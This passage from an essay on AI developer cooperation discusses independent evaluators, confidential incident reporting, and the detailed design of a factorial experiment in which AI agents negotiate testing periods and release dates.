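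OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that they may well satisfy the accord, which asks only for independent auditors. A company that has made two promises can thus point to the weaker one. Mowshowitz hopes that this first phase will lead to fuller access.

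Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund its work, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer they have other significant business with. The American Conservative raises a similar concern about METR, because a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic.

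METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If each company pledged to limit the computing power it spends on capability research, METR could confirm compliance without revealing capabilities, but nobody has given it that task. If either company also had to pause because of METR's findings at the other, METR would become the mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, and the arrangement would face the same legal uncertainty as theirs.

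### Reporting incidents in confidence

Information about accidents and near misses is among the most useful that a developer can give its rivals. Felstead lists incident sharing among the ways developers could cooperate, since it would help each avoid repeating another's mistakes. But the company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment, while its rivals get most of the benefit.

Suppose three developers each have one near miss a year. Publishing it costs a developer 8 in lawsuits and lost customers, and the lesson is worth 3 to each of the others. If all three publish, each gains 6 and loses 8, so they are better off not publishing. If they instead report to a third party that removes their names and passes on the lessons, the cost might fall to 1, and each would gain 5 overall. Each would still do better by 1 if it didn't report its own incident. The third party could remove this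 incentive by sharing lessons only with developers that contribute, but it would need to know whether a developer that reported nothing had no incidents or was hiding one, which an embedded evaluator could find out.

American aviation has long used a scheme of this kind. Pilots and other staff report safety problems to the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details before passing the reports on. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation can avoid some penalties. AI developers would be harder to disguise, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, compared with many thousands of pilots. Anyone who followed the news could tell which company had reported 1,200 escaped agents.

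Confidentiality may work better for employees. METR has proposed that developers allow it to interview staff privately. A regulator that receives an anonymous accusation may have no way to check it, but an evaluator with access to internal records can look for evidence without revealing who spoke. This lowers the risk to the employee, and the company can still be held responsible for what the evaluator finds.

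The candour depends on withholding information from everybody outside the arrangement. Customers can't avoid a careless developer if they don't know which one it is, and a victim can't repair a breach or claim compensation without knowing that it happened. One compromise would keep near misses confidential but require a developer to identify itself whenever an incident harms somebody outside the company. Developers would then have a reason to classify serious incidents as near misses, so somebody independent would have to classify them.

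## How to design an experiment that compares channels

Suppose a researcher wants to know how three properties of a channel affect agreement between AI agents that represent imaginary developers. The agents can exchange text or only offers, can be identified or anonymous, and can bargain directly or through a mediator.

### A bargain over testing time and release dates

Two fictional developers, Alder and Birch, each have a new model ready. Their agents negotiate over two terms. The first is how many weeks, from 0 to 12, both developers will test their models before either releases. The second is how long a head start, from 0 to 4 weeks, one developer may then take over the other. If the agents don't agree, both developers release immediately and score 0.

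Each developer has two private numbers. The first, from −2 to 4 points, is its value for each week of shared testing. It is positive if the developer gains more from the lower risk of an accident than it loses from the delay. The second, from 1 to 6 points, is what the developer gains for each week it releases ahead of its rival and loses for each week it releases behind. Each agent knows its own developer's numbers but only the possible range of the rival's. In the example below, Alder's numbers are 3 and 2, and Birch's are −1 and 5.

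| Testing | Release | Alder's gain | Birch's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | Same day | 36 | −12 | 24 |
| 6 weeks | Birch 2 weeks ahead | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| 12 weeks | Birch 4 weeks ahead | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| No agreement | Both at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Birch would refuse 12 weeks of testing without a concession in return. The agents do best if Alder gets the testing it wants and Birch gets the early release. Compromising halfway on both terms benefits both agents but yields only half of the 36 points available. Neither agent can find the best package from its own numbers alone, so they have a reason to communicate.

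If testing has negative value for both developers, no deal can benefit both, because testing hurts both and an early release for one hurts the other. The researcher includes some of these scenarios to see whether agents walk away, and analyses them separately. In the main experiment, an accepted package is binding, as if an outside evaluator enforced it.

### Eight channels

On offer-only channels, the agents exchange only packages such as "12 weeks, Birch 4 weeks ahead". On text channels, they can add up to 60 words to each package. On identified channels, each agent sees its rival's name and a record of how often the rival's claims in past negotiations proved true. The researcher assigns good and bad records equally often, because otherwise the effect of knowing who a rival is would be mixed with the effect of seeing a good record. Because the records are assigned at random, the experiment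 measures how agents respond to a reputation, not how useful an accurate one would be.

On mediated channels, packages go to a third agent that forwards them and suggests a package of its own. Combining the three properties in every possible way gives eight channels, and researchers call this a factorial design. Every negotiation then provides evidence about all three properties. Researchers can also test whether one property changes the effect of another. For example, a record of honesty should matter more when agents can make claims, so identification should help more on text channels than on offer-only ones.

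The researcher draws 400 scenarios in which both developers could gain and 100 in which they could not, and runs each scenario once on each of the eight channels, for a total of 4,000 negotiations. Each negotiation uses fresh copies of the agents with no memory of other negotiations. A coin toss decides who makes the first offer in each scenario, and that choice stays the same on every channel. The negotiations run in random order, so that a change in the model or its software during the experiment doesn't affect one channel more than another.

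The main comparison is the agreement rate on the four text channels minus the rate on the four offer-only channels, in scenarios where both agents could gain. The researcher writes this down before seeing any results, because with 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will be "significant" at the 5% level.

### What must stay the same

Both kinds of channel should allow the same number of proposals, for example four in total, and have the same deadline. If agents with text could also ask questions in separate turns, they might do better because of the extra turns rather than the words. Extra messages alone improved GPT-5.1's results in Erdogan and colleagues' barter game. Attaching the text to the proposals keeps the number of turns equal.

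Writing also gives a language model room to reason. Eisenstein and colleagues asked pairs of agents questions about two pictures, with each agent seeing only one. They varied the number of turns but kept the limit on total words the same. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could not think privately before writing, its accuracy rose from 53.2% with two turns to 59.3% with 16. When it could, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 58.8%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that thinking and dialogue may sometimes play similar roles. Agents on every channel should therefore get the same private space to reason before each proposal. Otherwise, text could appear to improve communication when it only helped each agent to reason.

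The instructions for every channel should contain the same facts and be about the same length. The text channels need an extra sentence to explain the messages, so the offer-only instructions should include a neutral sentence of the same length. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used such a sentence when testing how descriptions of a company's executive affected agents in an AI race. Similarly, an anonymous channel can display "no name or record available" where an identified channel displays the name and record.

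A mediator changes the route that messages take and also brings its own aim. To separate these effects, the researcher can add two versions. In one, the third agent forwards everything unchanged, which tests the effect of the route. In the other, the agents deal directly but both see the mediator's suggested package, which tests the effect of the advice.

### Controls

Even a clean difference between two channels can have several explanations. Each of these controls can rule out one of them.

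| Control | How to run it | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | Each agent submits one sealed package, and they have a deal only if the packages match | The agents would have agreed without communicating |
| Irrelevant text | Each proposal comes with 60 words on an unrelated subject | Any text would have had the same effect |
| One agent with full information | One agent sees all four private numbers and chooses the package with the largest total gain | The model can't work out a good package |
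| Full disclosure | Both agents see all four numbers and then negotiate | The agents missed good deals only because they lacked information |
| Equilibrium or Bayesian benchmark | A program calculates or plays a rational strategy | Bare offers can't convey enough to find a deal |

Yao and colleagues combined the first, third and fourth of these controls in their resource game, so they could tell that neither poor arithmetic nor hidden projects fully explained the failures.

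The no-message control can show that a task doesn't measure communication. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a well-known benchmark in which six agents negotiate five issues about building a sports complex. A lead agent makes the final proposal, which needs support from at least five of the six, including both agents with a veto. The original researchers presented the game as a test of cooperation, communication and negotiation.

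García and colleagues had the lead agent propose a deal after reading only the public description of the game. With GPT-4o mini, the lead agent succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 80% when all six agents negotiated. It could guess most of what it needed from the description and the parties' names. For example, the Environmental League was bound to oppose permanent damage to the local ecology. The other agents didn't vote, because software accepted any deal that met their minimum scores.

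These percentages come from ten runs each, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. The comparison gives no sign that communication helped, but it doesn't prove that communication was useless. García and colleagues recommend games in which agents cast their own votes, some acceptable deals are better for everyone than others, and an agent working alone does badly. Alder and Birch's game meets these conditions, because the private numbers are random and can't be inferred from the developers' names.

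The irrelevant text used as a placebo needs as much care as the real messages. Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions by a small Qwen model with different text in its prompt and calculated how likely the model was to change its action from one round to the next. Its partner's real message lowered that probability by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, and unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. But when they formatted the same unrelated text as a message from the partner, the probability rose by 8.2 points. Depending on the placebo, a researcher could conclude that more than half of the effect came from having any extra text, or that none of it did. Running both versions separates the effect of extra text from the effect of receiving a strange message.

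### How well a rational agent could do

Alder and Birch's game has only 117 possible packages, so a computer can check them all to find the maximum total gain. But agents that don't know each other's numbers may be unable to reach that maximum however well they play. A fairer benchmark is a Bayesian agent, a program that assigns a probability to each type of rival and updates these probabilities after each reply.

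Suppose the program represents Alder, whose numbers are again 3 and 2. To keep the example short, the program considers only two possible values for Birch on testing, −1 and 3, and two on each week's lead, 2 and 5. It treats all four combinations as equally likely, assumes that Birch will accept any package that gives it a gain, and looks only one offer ahead.

| Alder's offer | Alder's gain if Birch accepts | Types of Birch that accept | Alder's expected gain |
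|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks, Alder 4 weeks ahead | 44 | 2 of 4 | 22 |
| 12 weeks, Birch 3 weeks ahead | 30 | 3 of 4 | 22.5 |
| 7 weeks, Birch 4 weeks ahead | 13 | 4 of 4 | 13 |

The program makes the second offer. If Birch refuses, its numbers must be −1 and 2, so the program offers 7 weeks of testing with Birch 4 weeks ahead, which gives Alder 13 and Birch 1. So two bare offers are enough to reach a deal with any of the four types, provided Birch doesn't hold out for more. If language-model agents often failed in the same situation, the limits of bare offers would not fully explain the failures. Text that improved the agents' results might be making up for their poor use of offers.

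Qian, Zhu and colleagues used this kind of benchmark in a chip-trading game (*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 2026). Players traded in groups of three, and each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. Players took turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals in total, and could not send free text. After 216 people had played, Qian and colleagues gave the same chips and values to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian programs.

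With three colours, people realised 59% of the maximum gain and GPT-4o 62%. Across games with two, three and four colours, the Bayesian programs realised 74–80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42–45%. The Bayesian results suggest that people and GPT-4o could have recovered much of the roughly 40% they missed by making better offers, even without talking. A researcher who compared them only with the maximum would attribute the whole loss to their inability to talk.

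People and GPT-4o also reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss, and the other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they offered, and the others in their groups often refused. Measuring only the total gain would have hidden these differences, which could matter a lot when GPT-4o faces a tougher opponent.

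### What to measure

The agreement rate is a poor measure for comparing channels if agents almost always agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents with text agreed 98.9% of the time, so a better channel could have raised the rate by only 1.1 percentage points. A researcher would need about 2,300 negotiations per channel to distinguish 98% agreement from 99%. Researchers can still detect a worse channel with such a task, as Liang and Xu did when they removed the text, but they can't use it to rank several channels that all work well.

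The researcher should therefore run a pilot and adjust the difficulty until agents on the offer-only channels agree in perhaps 60% of the scenarios where both could gain. Allowing fewer proposals or adding a third term would make the task harder. The results will then show how channels compare in difficult negotiations, but the agreement rate will be a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary ones.

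The researcher should also record the share of the available surplus that the agents realise, counting each impasse as zero, and how they divide it.

Accounting for delay can reverse a ranking. In the supply contract, Qwen3-Max realised 98.7% of the surplus, about the same as Gemini-2.5-Flash, but it took 3.75 rounds on average compared with 2.45. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of later deals, Qwen3-Max's figure fell to 50.8% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's to 79.3%. They treat this as a stress test because a round between language models takes seconds. Alder and Birch's agents could also finish in minutes, so extra rounds would matter only if each one needed the developers' approval.

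An experiment should count deals that lose money for one side separately, because a channel that encourages agents to say yes could increase both good deals and losing ones. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, earlier-generation models accepted losing contracts 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0% for flagships.

To measure whether agents keep promises, the researcher can run extra negotiations in which the testing term is not binding. After the deal, each agent decides how many of the agreed weeks its developer will spend on testing. Each skipped week gives the agent's own developer 1 point and takes 2 from the rival. The researcher then measures the proportion of agreed weeks that each developer completes. This works on every channel, whereas counting broken promises in the text would not work on offer-only channels.

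Errors in reading the results can also favour one channel. A program can read an accepted package directly, but terms agreed in conversation need interpretation. Liang and Xu used GPT-4o-mini to extract the terms and checked a sample of 300 negotiations with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal, and they agreed on the payment in all but one of 276 deals. In that one, GPT-4o-mini had written a price per unit instead of a total. Alder and Birch's agents avoid most of this problem by entering packages in a fixed form even when they can also write messages.

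### How many negotiations are enough

Suppose the pilot shows 60% agreement on offer-only channels, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 70%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent negotiations needed on each channel is:

*n* = [1.96√(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

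Here 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 comes from the power, and 0.65 is the average of the two agreement rates. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so smaller differences require far more data. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 negotiations per channel.

The word "independent" is important. A researcher could run 40 scenarios nine times each and get 360 negotiations, but if a scenario is hard, all nine runs will tend to fail. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction for this, called the design effect:

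1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and the ICC (intracluster correlation) measures how alike results from the same scenario are. With nine runs and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 3.4, so the 360 negotiations provide only as much information as about 106 independent ones. New scenarios therefore add more information than repeats of old ones. Many researchers seem to neglect this kind of problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

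Running the same scenarios on both channels makes the similarity an advantage, because the researcher can compare each scenario's results on one channel with its results on the other. Suppose the results were as follows.

| | Agreement with text | Impasse with text |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with offers only** | 52% | 8% |
| **Impasse with offers only** | 18% | 22% |

The agreement rates are still 60% and 70%, but the channel made no difference in 74% of scenarios, so only the other 26% provide evidence about which is better. Detecting the difference would now take about 202 scenarios on each channel, compared with 356 for unmatched negotiations. Matching would save nothing if scenarios did not differ in difficulty. The 400 scenarios in Alder and Birch's experiment are therefore enough to compare any two channels, and the main comparison has even more data because it combines four channels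 on each side.

To calculate the uncertainty, the researcher draws 400 scenarios at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and keeps all eight negotiations from each scenario together. They calculate the difference between text and offers, repeat the procedure 10,000 times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of results. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way, and Lorè and colleagues did the same with pairs of agents. With only a few dozen scenarios, this range would be less reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for confidence intervals also fail in small evaluations and when questions come in groups.

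To claim that two channels are equivalent, the researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would still be unimportant, such as 3 percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough to show equivalence. It also helps to run one channel twice under different labels. If the analysis finds a difference between the two sets of results more often than chance would explain, something is wrong with the procedure.

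### Choosing models and wording the instructions

Pairing different models can help to show whether text makes a model persuasive or easy to persuade, which pairing copies of one model cannot do. Each model has to play both roles, though. When Liang and Xu swapped the buyer and seller roles between two providers' flagship models, the division of the surplus shifted by 7–18 percentage points.

Results from pairing copies of the same model may also be a poor guide to how well different models work together. Under strong conflict in Yao and colleagues' game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 mini reached 79.8% of the highest joint score, but pairs of copies reached only 63.7% and 68.2%. Testing two models in all four combinations would bring Alder and Birch's experiment to 16,000 negotiations.

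The wording of the instructions can matter more than the channel. When García and colleagues changed which reasoning steps GPT-4o mini had to follow, its success rate in the six-party game varied from 30% to 80%, although they ran each version only ten times. The researcher should write several versions of the instructions and use each equally often on every channel. If text helps with one version and hurts with another, the average effect would not describe either version well.

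An agent may also make sensible-looking offers without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked for this before interpreting their agents' choices in an AI race game, using an audit that included 41 questions on the rules, the payoffs and the current state of play. Some models remembered the rules well but were poor at keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing the labels for their choices could alter how they played, even though the rules stayed the same.

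The researcher might similarly test Alder's agent by asking what it would gain from 8 weeks of testing if Birch were 2 weeks ahead. The correct answer is 20 points. Before the experiment, the researcher should decide what to do with models that fail these tests and with negotiations in which an agent sends an unreadable offer. Dropping those negotiations could bias the comparison if they are more common on one channel, so the researcher should report the results with and without them.

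Companies update and withdraw their models, so the researcher should use a fixed version and record its exact name. Newer models may not work with an old set-up. Qian and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini in their chip game, but neither could reliably propose valid trades. If a later experiment gives a different result, rerunning the old model, where possible, can show whether the difference comes from the model or from something else.

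Other researchers need the full instructions, transcripts and code to repeat an experiment. García and colleagues had to work out some of the original benchmark's prompts themselves, and found a bug in its code that had produced the wrong number of acceptable deals. A good replication would use new scenarios as well as the original ones, to check that the result does not depend on which scenarios were chosen first.

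### What simulated developers can show

The experiment can provide direct evidence about how particular AI agents negotiate this kind of agreement, but applying the results to real developers requires much stronger assumptions. The agents receive exact values for testing and early release, but a real developer's executives may disagree about both. Real talks can also last for months and involve lawyers and governments. Running another 4,000 negotiations would reduce random error but would not make Alder and Birch more realistic.

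Language models' training data also includes a lot of writing about AI safety. An agent told that it represents an AI developer might support testing because responsible developers do so in that writing, whatever numbers the researcher gives it. The researcher can check this by keeping the numbers and changing the story, for example to two carmakers negotiating crash tests and launch dates. If a text channel helps equally in both versions, the result probably doesn't depend on what the agents learned about AI developers in training.

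A comparison with people would be more informative. Pham and colleagues compared their agents' choices with those of the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's race. They found that models with similar overall rates of unsafe development could respond very differently to their rivals, and that people were more diverse than the agents. Agents could therefore match the average person's behaviour and still give a misleading picture of what a particular executive might do. Pham and colleagues treat their findings as exploratory and do not use the agents as substitutes for people. *TradeWar* (2026), which simulates trade negotiations between AI agents, warns against using its results to recommend real policies.

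The researcher could also give people the same scenarios and channels as the agents, as Qian and colleagues did in their experiment with chips, and recruit some experienced negotiators. If text helped both people and agents, it would be a more promising choice for talks between developers, although the stakes in the experiment would be far lower than in real talks. If text helped only agents, the result would still matter to developers that let agents handle part of a negotiation. Simulations can also expose practical faults in a channel, such as a mediator that reveals one side's private numbers to the other, before anyone relies on it.
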